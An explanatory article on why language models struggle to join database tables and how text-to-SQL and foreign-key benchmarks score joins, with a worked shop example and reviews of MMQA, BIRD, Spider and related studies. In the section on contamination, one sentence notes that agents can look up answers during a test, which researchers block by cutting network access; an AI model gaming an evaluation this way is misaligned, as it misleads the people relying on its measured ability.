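# Why language models struggle to join tables, and how the gap is measured

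## What must be known to join two tables?

Databases usually spread information over several tables. A shop, for example, records its customers in one table and their orders in another so that it doesn't have to copy a customer's name and city into every order. Many questions then need both tables, such as how much customers in Lisbon have ordered. Answering them requires a join, which combines rows from two tables wherever a stated condition holds between them. Codd (1970) defined the join in *A Relational Model of Data for Large Shared Data Banks*, and databases still rely on it.

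Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, now do some of this work. Given a question in ordinary words, the model has to work out which tables hold the answer and how their rows correspond. Models have a reputation for doing this badly, but many of the best-known low scores come from models that are now old, so the reputation needs testing. Testing it requires a clear idea of what knowledge a person or model needs to join two tables correctly.

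### A shop with three customers

Customers:

| cust_id | name | city |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ana | Lisbon |
| 2 | Ben | Oslo |
| 3 | Chen | Lisbon |

Orders:

| order_no | client | amount |
|---|---|---|
| 101 | 1 | 50 |
| 102 | 1 | 30 |
| 103 | 2 | 20 |

Payments:

| pay_id | order_ref | paid |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 101 | 25 |
| 2 | 101 | 25 |
| 3 | 102 | 30 |
| 4 | 103 | 20 |

Each row of Customers describes a person, each row of Orders describes an order, and each row of Payments describes a payment. Ana paid for order 101 in two instalments of 25, so that order has two rows in Payments. The schema is the list of tables and columns, together with any links the designer has declared between them.

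A primary key identifies each row of its table. Here the primary keys are cust_id, order_no and pay_id. *Constraints*, a page in the PostgreSQL database manual, says that every row must have a value for the key and that no value may repeat. The city column cannot be a key because Lisbon appears twice. The name column has no repeats among these three customers, but it would if a second Ana signed up, so a column is not a key just because its current values are unique. Sometimes a key needs more than one column. In the manual's example table of order items, identifying a row takes both the product number and the order number.

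A foreign key is a column whose values refer to the key of another table. The client column in Orders is a foreign key, since the 1 next to order 101 means customer 1, Ana. The order_ref column in Payments is another. If the designer declares client as a foreign key, PostgreSQL will reject any new order whose client number does not appear in Customers.

### From a condition to an answer

The join condition for the Lisbon question is that client equals cust_id. One can picture the database comparing each of the three customers with each of the three orders, and keeping those of the nine pairs in which the two numbers agree. PostgreSQL's *Joins Between Tables* describes joins this way, with the warning that real systems usually find the same pairs by faster means. Three pairs survive:

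| name | city | order_no | amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Lisbon | 101 | 50 |
| Ana | Lisbon | 102 | 30 |
| Ben | Oslo | 103 | 20 |

Two of these rows belong to Lisbon, and their amounts add up to 80, which is the right answer. In SQL, the standard language for querying databases, the whole request takes three lines:

```
SELECT SUM(amount)
FROM Customers JOIN Orders ON client = cust_id
WHERE city = 'Lisbon';
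```

Chen is missing from the result because an inner join like this one keeps only rows that have a match in the other table, and Chen has no orders. A left outer join with Customers on the left keeps every customer and leaves blanks where no order matches, so the result gains a fourth row with Chen, Lisbon and two empty cells. The sum stays at 80, but the average per Lisbon customer is 80 if Chen is left out and 40 if Chen counts as a customer who ordered nothing. The right average depends on what the person asking meant, which can't be determined from the tables.

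Adding a table that the question does not need can do more damage. Suppose the query also joins Payments, on the condition that order_ref equals order_no. Order 101 has two payments, so it now appears twice, each time with its full amount:

| name | city | order_no | amount | paid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Lisbon | 101 | 50 | 25 |
| Ana | Lisbon | 101 | 50 | 25 |
| Ana | Lisbon | 102 | 30 | 30 |
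| Ben | Oslo | 103 | 20 | 20 |

The Lisbon amounts now add up to 130. Both join conditions are correct, and the database reports no error. This is row multiplication, where a row that matches several others repeats once for each of them and inflates any later sum or count.

Google Cloud's *understanding symmetric aggregates*, a help page for the business-analysis tool Looker, shows the same error with a shop whose three orders total $124.84. After the orders are joined with the six rows that list their items, the same sum gives $223.44. Removing repeated amounts would not fix the total, because two of the orders cost $50.36 each and one of them would be removed too. Looker instead uses the primary key to count each order once, which works only if an analyst has entered the right key. So whoever writes a query needs to know both the join condition and how many rows on one side can match a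 single row on the other.

### Longer routes and looser matches

Answering a question sometimes requires a table that the question doesn't mention. "How much money has come in from Lisbon?" is about customers and payments, but the Payments table has no customer column, so the query must join Customers to Orders and then Orders to Payments. This chain of joins is called a join path. Here the payments add up to 25 + 25 + 30 = 80, the same total as before, because Ana has paid in full.

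The path depends on the designer's choices as well as on the facts. *Same Data, Different Schemas* (2026), a study of how well models write queries when the same facts are stored in databases with different structures, uses a social network as its example. The link from a piece of content to its producer's account can be a column in the content table or a separate table with one column for each side. The shop could likewise replace the client column with a table PlacedBy (order_no, cust_id). The facts about the customers would stay the same, but every path from a customer to an order amount would be one join longer.

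Even when a path between tables exists, following it can give the wrong answer, a problem Codd named the connection trap. Suppose one table lists the parts that each supplier makes, and another lists the parts that each project uses. Joining them on the part doesn't reliably show which projects each supplier supplies, because two suppliers may make the same bolt and a project that uses it may buy it from only one of them. The shop example avoids this problem because each order belongs to exactly one customer, so every payment can be traced to one person.

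All the joins so far match rows on equal numbers. *TABJOINBENCH* (De, Wang and Gupta, 2026), a set of tests for methods that search for joinable tables, distinguishes exact, fuzzy and semantic joins. An exact join matches equal values. A fuzzy join allows for different spellings, as when another firm's table gives Ana's city as "Lisbon (PT)". A semantic join matches values that mean the same thing even if they look nothing alike, as when an old shipping ledger gives Ben's city as Kristiania, Oslo's name until 1925. A plain equals sign in SQL would miss both matches.

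### Where the evidence for a link comes from

So far we have assumed that client refers to cust_id. A model given an unfamiliar database has to work this out, and the obvious method, comparing the values in the two columns, can give the wrong answer.

Every value of cust_id (1, 2, 3) also occurs in pay_id (1, 2, 3, 4). Database researchers call this inclusion. *LLM-FK* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) treats two conditions as necessary for a foreign key: inclusion, and a target column that uniquely identifies its rows. The pair cust_id and pay_id meets both, but customer numbers are unrelated to payment numbers. Their values overlap because both columns count up from 1. A join on them runs without an error, but it attaches payment 2, which is half of Ana's order 101, to Ben, and payment 3, also Ana's, to Chen. As a result, the money received from Lisbon comes out at 55 instead of 80.

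In *Scalable Join Inference for Large Context Graphs* (2026), Tripathi, Shetye and colleagues at the software company Tursio warn of this case, serial numbers in two different tables. They also note the opposite problem, that missing or wrong values can break inclusion between columns that do belong together.

A declared foreign key is better evidence, where one exists. Column names help match order_no to order_ref, which share a word, but matching client to cust_id requires knowing that a client is a customer. Documents may explain what each column holds, or an analyst may have recorded the approved joins, as Looker's users do. Past queries are also evidence. If the shop's monthly report has joined client to cust_id for years, the link is probably real. Tripathi and colleagues extract joins from old queries and accept any that return rows. That check proves little on its own, since the incorrect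 join of cust_id to pay_id returns three rows. The main evidence for the join is that people were already using the query.

Many real databases lack declared keys. Döhmen, Geacu and colleagues (2024) collected about 211,000 schemas from the code-sharing site GitHub for *SchemaPile* and found no foreign keys in 45.9% of them. That figure somewhat overstates the problem, because 23.5% of the schemas have only one table and so have little to link. Without those, the share is still at least 29%. The search lowered the share by picking only files containing the words "FOREIGN KEY", which favours databases that declare links, while the processing raised it by discarding any link to a table outside the file. Tang and colleagues cite this work, among others, to support their statement that a "significant majority" of real databases have no foreign keys, but these counts don't support a claim that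 strong.

Often two tables are linked but nobody recorded the link. In *SchemaDB*, Christopher, Moore and Liebowitz (2021) searched schemas without foreign keys for columns whose name was exactly another table's name plus the name of one of its columns, such as customers_cust_id. This crude rule found likely links in about 20% of those schemas. It would find nothing in the shop, where the columns for both real links are named differently.

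Developers leave keys out mostly for practical reasons. Checking each new row against another table takes time, so developers of busy systems often leave the job to the application's own code, as Tang and colleagues describe. In companies where each service keeps its own database, it is also hard to declare a link between databases. Some systems accept declared keys but do not enforce them. According to *Overview of constraints*, Snowflake's standard tables do not check primary or foreign keys because checking would slow down data loading, and AWS's *Table constraints* gives the same rule for Amazon's Redshift. On such systems, a declared key records what a designer intended, but the data may contradict it. Data lakes, which are large stores of data from many sources, typically have no declared links, and De and colleagues add that the column names and values in these lakes rarely follow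 one convention.

### Five different tasks

Researchers test models on separate parts of this work. A good score on one part is weak evidence of skill at the others, because each test gives the model different material to start from.

When nobody knows where the data are, the first step is to find the right tables. De and colleagues give a method one table with one column singled out, plus a large collection of other tables, and the method has to rank the columns in the collection by how well they would join to that column. In the shop example, the method would receive Orders with client singled out and should rank cust_id near the top. Because one of the collections holds 13,106 tables, the language models in the study turn each column into a list of numbers instead of reading everything at once, and a search program looks for similar lists.

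Once the tables are available, the next step is to link their columns. Tang and colleagues show the model one pair of columns at a time and ask whether the first refers to the second. The model receives the table and column names, the data types, the smallest and largest values, a measure of how far the values in one column cover those in the other, and five sample rows. Other researchers show the model two tables and ask for every link between them.

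In record matching, the model has to work out which rows match. It receives two descriptions, such as "Ana, Lisbon" and "Anna M., Lisboa", and decides whether they refer to the same person.

In text-to-SQL, the task most people have in mind when they talk about models and databases, a model turns a question in ordinary language into a SQL query. It receives the question and the schema, sometimes with sample rows or notes about the data, and a database then runs the query and matches the rows. The model must get the tables, the conditions and the path right all at once, and avoid multiplying rows. MMQA, a set of multi-table questions from which De and colleagues took some of their material, supplies the tables each question needs and a reference query for comparison. A data agent, a model that runs queries and code over several steps, may start with little more than the question and access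 to the databases, and then has to find out the rest as it goes.

When a model carries out the join by reading, it receives the rows as text and must match them and produce the answer without a database. In the shop example, it would have to notice that both 1s in the client column mean Ana, look up Ana's city, and add 50 to 30. This is easy with three orders, but with several hundred, a model could know the right join condition and still skip a row, even though the same model might have written a correct query for a database to run.

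## How is a join scored, and what can a score miss?

Most text-to-SQL tests score only the final result. For each question, a person writes a correct query, known as the reference query. A test program runs it and the model's query on the same database and compares the rows they return. Execution accuracy is the share of questions on which the two results agree. This method accepts correct queries however they are written, but it also passes a query with a wrong join whenever that query happens to return the right rows.

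### A wrong join that passes

Suppose someone asks the shop for the city of the customer who placed the order of 30. That is order 102, which belongs to customer 1, so the answer is Ana's city, Lisbon. A model writes this query:

```
SELECT city
FROM Customers
JOIN Payments ON cust_id = pay_id
JOIN Orders ON order_ref = order_no
WHERE amount = 30;
```

The query links customer numbers to unrelated payment numbers. Payment 3 was for order 102, so the query assigns that order to customer 3, Chen. Chen also happens to live in Lisbon, so the test records a success.

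Zhong, Yu and Klein (2020), in *Semantic Evaluation for Text-to-SQL with Distilled Test Suites*, measured how common such accidents are on Spider, a widely used set of questions about many different databases. They ran the queries of 21 systems on many versions of each database instead of one. On average, 6.5% of a system's queries passed on the original database but failed on another version, rising to 11% on the hardest questions. These queries contained all kinds of errors, not only bad joins, and the systems date from 2020 or earlier.

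Sparse test data make the problem worse, as *Taming SQL Complexity* (2025) explains, because many wrong queries then return no rows and so agree with a reference query that also returns none. Joins are especially prone to this because a join on unrelated columns often matches no rows.

Some test programs also overlook repeated rows. BIRD, a newer set of questions about larger and messier databases, is one of the main benchmarks in the field. According to *SpotIt* (Klopfenstein, He and colleagues, 2025), a query passes on BIRD if its result contains the same distinct rows as the reference result, no matter how often each row appears. For example, a query for the numbers of all the shop's orders from Lisbon returns 101, 101 and 102 if it needlessly joins Payments, and BIRD's rule accepts that result. With the same join, a query for their total amount returns 130 rather than 80 and fails. The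 rule therefore catches row multiplication only when it changes a sum, a count or some other computed value.

Even when the answer is a count, two different queries can return the same number by chance. One BIRD question asks how many male patients with a certain diagnosis, tested between 1995 and 1997, did not stay in hospital. The reference query joins patients to their examinations and counts the resulting rows, so it would count a patient with two matching examinations twice. A model's query counted each patient once. Both returned 2 because no patient in the test database had two matching examinations.

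### Comparing the text of the queries

An older approach compares the queries themselves. In its plainest form, exact match requires the model's query to be identical to the reference. Spider's official script is less strict. It splits both queries into clauses and checks whether the two sets agree, so the order of the clauses doesn't matter.

For joins, this was much looser than execution accuracy, though it sounds stricter. Zhong and colleagues discovered that the script accidentally ignored join conditions. They ranked the 21 systems with the script and again with their own test on many databases, then compared the rankings using Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings agree completely and near 0 when they are unrelated. Tau was 0.40, and it rose to 0.91 after they repaired this one fault.

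Four years later, *ETM* (Ascoli, Kandikonda and Choi, 2024) still listed the fault among the script's problems. In its example, one query joins dogs to breeds on the breed's code, and another matches the dog's breed code to the breed's name. The script treats the two queries as the same, although they return different results.

Exact match also rejects correct queries. One of the most common cases Zhong and colleagues found was an unnecessary join that didn't change the result. To count cars with more than 150 horsepower, a model joined the table of car data to a table of car names. The count was right, but the extra table made the query's clauses differ from those in the reference query.

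Measures of text overlap give partial credit. BLEU, which comes from machine translation, is based on the share of the model's words and short phrases that also occur in the reference, with a penalty for output that is too short. ROUGE, which comes from summarisation, is usually based on the share of the reference's words or phrases that the model reproduced. For the question about the order of 30, the reference query could be:

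```
SELECT city FROM Customers JOIN Orders
ON client = cust_id WHERE amount = 30
```

Counting each equals sign as a word, it has 14 words. A query that replaces client with order_no reproduces 13 of them, or 93%, and returns nothing, because no order number equals a customer number. A correct query can do the same job without the word JOIN:

```
SELECT city FROM Customers WHERE cust_id IN
(SELECT client FROM Orders WHERE amount = 30)
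```

It reproduces only 11 of the 14 words, or 79%. The join condition is a small part of the text, so whether it is right barely affects the text overlap score.

### Scoring the join conditions

A more direct method is to list the join conditions a model proposes and compare them with the correct ones. Three numbers summarise the comparison:

- Precision = correct conditions proposed / all conditions proposed
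- Recall = correct conditions proposed / all correct conditions
- F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The query for the Lisbon total that needlessly joins Payments uses two conditions, client = cust_id and order_ref = order_no, while the reference uses only the first. Precision is 1/2, recall is 1, and F1 is 2 × 1/2 × 1 / (3/2) = 2/3. The query that found Chen's city scores 0, since neither of its conditions is in the reference.

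Plain accuracy would be a poor substitute because most pairs of columns are unrelated. The shop has 27 pairs of columns from different tables, and only two are real links. A program that always answered "no link" would be right on 25 of the 27, or 93%, but have a recall of 0. The same reasoning applies to record matching, where researchers compute precision, recall and F1 over pairs of rows instead of pairs of columns.

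Join-condition F1 can also be misleading. It deducts the same amount for an unnecessary join whether or not the join changes the result. In the question about the order of 30, adding Payments with the correct conditions doesn't change the result, because that order has a single payment, but F1 is still 2/3. A correct query can also lose points for using different conditions from the reference. If the reference links table A to B and B to C on the same customer number, a query that links A to B and A to C returns the same rows. Only one of its two conditions appears in the reference, so F1 is 1/2.

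Table search returns a ranked list, which is usually scored by precision at k, the share of the first k results that are correct. If a search for columns that join to client returns cust_id, pay_id and city, in that order, precision at 1 is 1 and precision at 3 is 1/3. No search could score higher than 1/3 on the first three results, because cust_id is the only column in the shop that client refers to. A low precision at k can therefore result from having fewer than k correct columns to find, as well as from a poor search.

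### Counting several attempts

Models often give different answers when asked twice. Pass@k is the estimated chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. Ma, Shankar and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Agents Answer Your Data Questions?*, run each data agent five times on each question and compute:

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

Here n is the number of attempts, c is the number that succeeded, and C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. The fraction is the chance that k attempts drawn at random from the n are all failures. With 2 successes in 5 attempts, pass@1 is 1 − 3/5 = 0.4. For pass@3, only one of the 10 ways to choose three attempts contains all three failures, so the result is 1 − 1/10 = 0.9.

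So an agent that fails more often than it succeeds can have a pass@3 of 0.9. That helps a user only if something can pick out the right attempt. If three attempts at the Lisbon total return 80, 130 and 55, nothing in the numbers shows which join was correct. In *NL2SQLBench*, Hou, Pei and colleagues use a simpler version of pass@k, which counts the questions on which at least one of k candidate queries is right. They tested systems that write up to 20 candidates and then choose one. Accuracy after that choice was lower than pass@5, so the systems often discarded a correct query.

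Ma and colleagues score each attempt with programs that check only whether the agent's reply contains the complete correct answer. The programs ignore any errors alongside it, because detecting them automatically would be hard. If the correct answer is three books and a loose join produces five, including those three, the attempt passes.

### Stricter ways to compare queries

The false success with Chen disappears if Chen moves to Oslo, because the wrong query then returns Oslo while the reference still returns Lisbon. Zhong and colleagues automate the search for data that expose wrong queries. They first make slightly altered copies of each reference query, such as by swapping a column name, changing a number or deleting a phrase. Then they generate 1,000 random databases for each schema and keep a small set, 42 on average, that separates the reference from as many altered copies as possible.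 A model's query passes only if it returns the same result as the reference on every database in the set. They checked by hand 100 queries that this test accepted and exact match rejected, and all 100 were correct.

The method depends on declared foreign keys. When one column is declared as a reference to another, the generator fills it with values from that other column, so that joins find matches. Without the declaration, the two columns would mostly hold unrelated random values. Correct and incorrect joins would then both tend to return nothing, and the test would be much less able to tell them apart on the databases where the joins are hardest to work out.

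Klopfenstein and colleagues search directly for a database on which the two queries return different results. Their program, SpotIt, turns the queries into a logical formula that can be true only if such a database exists, and a solver looks for one. No program can decide equivalence for every pair of queries, so SpotIt limits the search to tables of at most five rows. That is usually enough, and when such a database exists within the limit, SpotIt typically finds it in seconds. When they applied SpotIt to ten systems' answers on BIRD, accuracy fell by 10.2 to 14.3 percentage points, and the first-place system dropped to fourth.

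Those drops overstate the models' mistakes. In the paper's review of 50 of the leading system's queries that SpotIt found to differ from the reference, the model's query was at fault in only 26%. More often the reference query was wrong. On 36 questions, all ten systems passed the ordinary test but disagreed with the reference under SpotIt. By the paper's count, 31 of these had a faulty reference, three had an ambiguous question and only two showed real model errors. A stricter comparison with a wrong reference can make the score less accurate.

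Ascoli and colleagues compare the structure of queries instead of their results. Their program converts each query into a tree and rewrites the tree using rules that hold under stated conditions, some of which the program checks against the schema. Unlike Spider's script, it compares join conditions. One rule removes some unnecessary joins. For example, a query that lists order amounts gives the same rows with or without a join to Customers, because each order matches exactly one customer. The rule does not remove a join to Payments, because an order can match several payments. It can therefore distinguish harmless extra joins from those that multiply rows, while join-condition F1 cannot.

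### Scoring each stage separately

Many text-to-SQL systems select the relevant tables and columns, write one or more candidate queries, and then revise them or choose among them. NL2SQLBench, the test framework by Hou and colleagues, scores each step. It computes precision, recall and F1 for the selected tables and, separately, for the selected columns. It records the shares of written queries that are correct, that run but give a wrong result, and that fail with an error. For revision, it tracks how many wrong queries become right and how many right ones become wrong.

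The separate scores show differences that the final result does not. On BIRD, MAC-SQL kept 99.8% of the tables its queries needed, but it filtered out so few others that only about a third of the tables it kept were relevant. In one experiment, four systems received the correct tables and columns, and the rest of the process stayed the same. Execution accuracy rose for all four, in one case from 59.7% to 69.1%. That system still failed on nearly a third of the questions.

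Some of those remaining failures must be join errors, but NL2SQLBench does not show how many, because its F1 scores cover tables and columns but not join conditions. Hou and colleagues list wrong join paths and missing intermediate tables among the typical faults in queries that run but return a wrong result, along with wrong filters and wrong grouping. The two models they tested, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o mini, are no longer among the best, so the measures will stay useful longer than the scores.

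*Text-to-SQL Evaluation Toolkit* (Hassanzadeh, Perlitz and colleagues, 2026) describes IBM's Text2SQL-Eval, a program that combines more than twelve measures. These fall into three families, which are variants of execution accuracy, comparisons of query structure, and verdicts from a language model acting as a judge. The basic variant of execution accuracy requires the results to match exactly. Another excludes empty results, so two queries don't count as a match just because both found nothing. A third also allows missing or extra columns, and the usage example on PyPI's *text2sql eval toolkit* page prints this most lenient variant. Two studies can therefore both report "execution accuracy" but use different criteria for a correct result.

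The toolkit's logic SQL mode comes closer to testing joins. It replaces the columns the model chose to return with those from the reference query, then runs the edited query. A model that joined and filtered correctly but returned customer names instead of numbers no longer fails. However, the score still combines joins with filters and grouping.

The judge matters most outside tests, when employees ask a company's system new questions. *Agent-Agnostic Evaluation of SQL Accuracy in Production Text-to-SQL Systems* (2026) notes that nobody has written reference queries for these questions. Execution accuracy therefore cannot be computed, but a judging model can still assess the system's query. If the judge doesn't know which columns belong together, it may approve the same wrong join.

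### When the reference is wrong

All these scores except the judge's rely on the reference being correct. *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards* (Jin, Choi and colleagues, 2026) tested that assumption on two sets of questions. BIRD Mini-Dev, an official subset of BIRD, has 498 distinct questions. Spider 2.0-Snow, a successor to Spider with much longer queries, has 547 questions, 121 of which had public reference queries.

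In the audit, an AI agent built on OpenAI's o3 model ran checking queries against the database and wrote a report on each example. Two people then independently reviewed every example the agent flagged, and the team of four discussed any disagreement. Finally, the team looked for the same faults in other questions about the same database, and for BIRD they added 161 errors that the company Arcwise had already found.

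The audit found errors in 263 of the 498 BIRD examples (52.8%) and 76 of the 121 Spider 2.0-Snow examples (62.8%). An example counted as erroneous if the query did not match the question, misread the data or relied on false outside knowledge, or if the question was ambiguous, so these figures are not the share of reference queries that are wrong. Ambiguity affected 78 of the BIRD examples and 18 of the Spider examples. The audit probably missed some errors, because the reviewers did not check every example that the agent had passed, and the agent had failed to flag 23 of the 161 errors Arcwise had identified. The Spider figure is for the August 2025 queries, which the benchmark's makers updated that October.

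Misreading the data was the most common fault in both sets, and several of the examples are the kinds of join errors that models also make. In a student club database, an event can have several rows in the budget table, but three reference queries did not add them up. Four Spider 2.0-Snow queries produced duplicate rows and did not remove them. Two queries joined on the wrong column when counting how often later patents cite a patent, although the annotators used the right column in a similar query. A model that joined correctly on these questions could be marked wrong. Jin and colleagues do not give a total for join errors.

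To see how much the faults matter, they drew 100 examples at random from BIRD's full development set and corrected 48 of them. They changed the reference query in 41 cases, the question in 19 and the accompanying notes in 17; some examples needed more than one of these changes. In six cases they also added rows to the database so that wrong queries would no longer pass by luck. Then they reran 16 publicly available systems.

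Twelve of the 16 systems scored higher on the corrected questions, and four scored lower, with the largest drop from 56% to 52%. CHESS went from 62% to 81% and from seventh place to a tie for first, while the former leader fell to seventh. The label errors had lowered measured accuracy for most of these systems, although Ma and colleagues cite this audit as evidence that such errors "inflate accuracy".

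With only 100 questions, each score has a standard error of four to five points, so a system can move a few places by chance, but sampling alone does not explain the reshuffle. Before the corrections, the ranking on the 100 questions correlated at 0.85 with the ranking on the full set. The rankings before and after the corrections correlated at only 0.32. Some of the gain also came from clearer questions. Of the 26 CHESS answers that changed from wrong to right, 12 involved a correction to the reference query alone, and the other 14 also involved a revision to the question or its notes.

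### Several right answers, and answers seen before

Some questions have more than one correct query. One BIRD question asks for the doctor's diagnosis, but both the patient table and the examination table have a diagnosis column. The question doesn't specify which one to use, and the choice determines which tables the query must join. Another asks who had the slowest third lap at the French Grand Prix without saying which year's race it means or whether to return a name or a number. Text2SQL-Eval accepts several reference queries for one question, which helps when someone has anticipated the alternatives. Jin and colleagues instead rewrote such questions until each had only one reading. This makes the score fairer but removes the ambiguity that real users' questions will contain.

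Published tests may also be contaminated, meaning that their questions and answers are in the text from which models learn. Ma and colleagues warn that this has happened with public text-to-SQL tests. A model that has seen many queries for the same database may recall which columns to join without remembering the test answers or inferring anything from the names or values. A high score on a familiar schema is therefore weaker evidence of skill than the same score on a private or newly built one. Agents can also look up answers during a test, so Ma and colleagues cut off network access to stop them from downloading the original data.

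### Which scores isolate joining?

Three queries on the shop's data show how the measures differ. Each query uses all three tables, although the question needs only Customers and Orders.

| Question | Join conditions used | Result | Execution accuracy | Table F1 | Join-condition F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| City of the customer with the order of 30 | cust_id = pay_id; order_ref = order_no | Lisbon (correct) | Pass | 0.80 | 0 |
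| Total ordered from Lisbon | client = cust_id; order_ref = order_no | 130 (should be 80) | Fail | 0.80 | 0.67 |
| Order numbers from Lisbon | client = cust_id; order_ref = order_no | 101, 101, 102 | Pass under BIRD's rule | 0.80 | 0.67 |

Table F1 is the same in every row because it measures only which tables the model chose. Only join-condition F1 singles out the meaningless link between customers and payments, and it is the best measure of whether a model knows which columns belong together. It does not show whether the extra join damaged the answer; checking that requires running the query and counting repeated rows.

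F1 over pairs of records measures only how well a model matches rows, and precision at k measures only how well it finds joinable columns. Execution accuracy, exact match and pass@k depend on joins but also on table choice, filters, arithmetic and output format. A low score on one of these three is evidence about joins only if the researchers also examined the failed queries, or changed the joins a question requires and kept everything else the same.

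## Can models tell which columns link two tables?

Published scores for this task range from about a third to nearly perfect. In one test, OpenAI's o1-preview, a reasoning model from September 2024, found 34% of the foreign keys in pairs of tables, while people found 95%. In another, DeepSeek-R1, first released four months later, got F1 scores between 0.69 and 1.00 on five databases. Models did not improve that much in four months, so differences between the tests probably account for much of the difference between the two models' scores.

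### Where the low scores come from

The 34% comes from *MMQA* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2025). They drew 5,000 samples of two or three tables from Spider's databases, generated SQL queries from 45 hand-written templates, and used models such as GPT-4 Turbo to turn the queries into questions. Two people with a computer science background wrote the answers and labelled the primary and foreign keys, and a third reviewed their disagreements. The final set has 2,591 questions on two tables and 721 on three.

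A model faces five tasks: find the tables a question needs, write a SQL query, answer the question by reading the tables, pick out the primary keys, and pick out the foreign keys. Only the last asks directly about links. These are the percentages for two of the models, each shown one worked example first, and for people:

| | Foreign keys, 2 tables | Foreign keys, 3 tables | Primary keys, 2 tables | Primary keys, 3 tables | Questions answered, 2 tables | Questions answered, 3 tables |
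|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 28.8 | 25.0 | 38.8 | 40.2 | 26.8 | 24.6 |
| o1-preview | 34.2 | 40.8 | 49.5 | 46.8 | 50.8 | 48.3 |
| People | 95.3 | 97.5 | 96.5 | 98.7 | 89.8 | 92.3 |

The other models in the test, including GPT-4, Gemini Pro and Llama 2, are as old or older. Researchers still use the questions, but for other purposes, such as table search and, in *TABQAWORLD* (2026), question answering. Newer evidence on finding keys has to come from other tests.

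The SQL scores from MMQA are weak evidence of how well models join tables, because Wu and colleagues graded the queries mainly by text overlap, with BLEU and ROUGE. They list as a limitation that they don't know whether the queries would return correct answers. Their test of table length is more informative. When models answered by reading the tables, accuracy declined slowly up to about 800 rows and then fell sharply, while the SQL scores declined slowly throughout. Wu and colleagues suggest that a model writing SQL needs only the column headers, so extra rows affect it less.

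### What the labels count as a foreign key

Some of MMQA's published numbers look wrong. The summary statistics for the two-table questions list an average of 3.35 primary keys and 2.81 foreign keys per table, in tables with about six columns. A table has only one primary key. That key can include several columns, but it would be strange for it to take up more than half the columns of an average table.

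The unit may be mislabelled. The same statistics list the "total tables" as 2,591, which is the number of two-table questions, so the averages could be per question. For two-table questions, that would mean about 1.7 key columns per table, which is believable. But the average for three-table questions is 2.41, or about 0.8 per table, so some tables would have no key column.

The results also seem to contain a copying error. Both with and without a worked example, GPT-4's row for three tables repeats six of the seven values in Gemini Pro's row for two tables, to two decimal places. Chance can't plausibly explain 12 matches out of 14, so GPT-4's three-table scores are best ignored. The o1-preview rows show no such repetition.

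The labels are a bigger problem for the main result. In the paper's main example, a Head table lists department heads, and a Management table records which head runs which department. Both tables have a Head ID column. By the usual definition, this column is the primary key in Head and a foreign key in Management that refers to Head. Wu and colleagues instead call the column in Head "both the foreign key and the primary key" of its table.

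If other tables were labelled like the Head example, a model could identify the link correctly and still lose marks. In the shop's Customers and Orders tables, the textbook answer is that client is the only foreign key, but labels in this style would also include cust_id. The score is the share of labelled columns that the model selects, so answering "client" would earn 50%.

The prompt does nothing to prevent this misunderstanding. It tells the model to select the foreign keys from two tables and return only a list. It does not define a foreign key or ask which column each one refers to.

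Two other results support this. A single worked example raised o1-preview's score on three tables from 32.3% to 40.8%, and GPT-3.5's on two tables from 19.3% to 28.8%. One example can show a model which columns the labellers wanted, but it can't teach it much about databases. o1-preview also answered about half the questions exactly right, and answering them generally requires following a link between tables, so it would be odd if it recognised only a third of the links.

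The human scores don't suffer from the same confusion, because they come from the experts, who knew what they meant by a foreign key.

### A clearer request gets better answers

Tang and colleagues borrowed the idea of asking about two tables at a time and used it as a baseline for their own system. Their prompt shows the first five rows of each table and asks for every foreign key between them. Each answer must name a table, its foreign-key column, and the table and column it refers to. A sample answer links a customer number in an orders table to the id in a customers table. The required format and the sample leave much less doubt about what counts as a link.

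The tests used five databases. TPC-H and TPC-E are standard benchmarks that imitate a trading business and a brokerage, respectively. Northwind and AdventureWorks are Microsoft's sample databases for a small retailer and a bicycle manufacturer. MusicBrainz is a real music encyclopedia. The table gives results for DeepSeek-R1 and the four-stage system described below.

| Database | Tables | True links | Column pairs | Pairs left after pruning | F1, one prompt per table pair | F1, four stages | F1, four stages, names removed |
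|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TPC-H | 8 | 9 | 3,721 | 49 | 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.67 |
| Northwind | 13 | 11 | 7,744 | 60 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.92 |
| TPC-E | 33 | 46 | 36,481 | 194 | 0.69 | 0.93 | 0.71 |
| AdventureWorks | 71 | 91 | 236,196 | 2,034 | 0.73 | 0.94 | 0.53 |
| MusicBrainz | 382 | 354 | 2,458,624 | 2,306 | 0.75 | 0.95 | 0.76 |

MMQA's measure is closer to recall than to F1 because it does not penalise extra columns. Recall for the single prompt was between 0.75 and 1.00, so comparing MMQA's scores with recall instead of F1 makes the gap between the two tests even wider.

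The difference in scores most likely comes mainly from the different labels and instructions. The amount of data in the prompt may also matter, because MMQA's tables average well over 1,000 rows and Tang's prompt shows only five. A stronger model does not explain the difference. Tang and colleagues gave the same prompt to Llama 3.3, an open model from late 2024 that does not reason at length before answering, and it scored between 0.61 and 0.95. Running one model with both prompts on the same tables would settle the question, but neither team did this.

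The single-prompt scores may be slightly too high. Tang and colleagues computed every score over only the pairs left after their system's pruning step, so a wrong link from the single prompt may not have counted as an error if pruning had already removed that pair. This rule doesn't raise the four-stage system's scores, because that system can only propose links from the remaining pairs, and with DeepSeek-R1 the pruning removed no true links.

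Even so, asking a model once per table pair did not clearly improve on older software. Fast-FK, a set of hand-weighted rules from 2014 that compares names and counts values, scored 0.86 on TPC-E, where DeepSeek-R1 scored 0.69. HOPF, another rule-based method, beat DeepSeek-R1 on MusicBrainz by 0.80 to 0.75. The model's errors there were more often false links than missed ones. It also tended to report only one link when two tables had several. In TPC-E, for example, a table of past holdings refers to the trade table through two columns, and prompts about whole tables typically turned up only one.

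### Why large schemas are harder

As a database gains columns, the number of possible links grows much faster than the number of real ones. Tang and colleagues count every ordered pair of columns, including each column paired with itself, so a database with n columns has n² possible links. TPC-H has 61 columns and 3,721 pairs, of which 9 are real links, or about 1 in 400. MusicBrainz has 1,568 columns and 2,458,624 pairs, of which only about 1 in 7,000 is a real link.

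False links become a bigger problem as the number of unrelated pairs grows. A judge that wrongly accepted one unrelated pair in a thousand would produce about four false links on TPC-H and nearly 2,500 on MusicBrainz, which is seven times the number of true links there.

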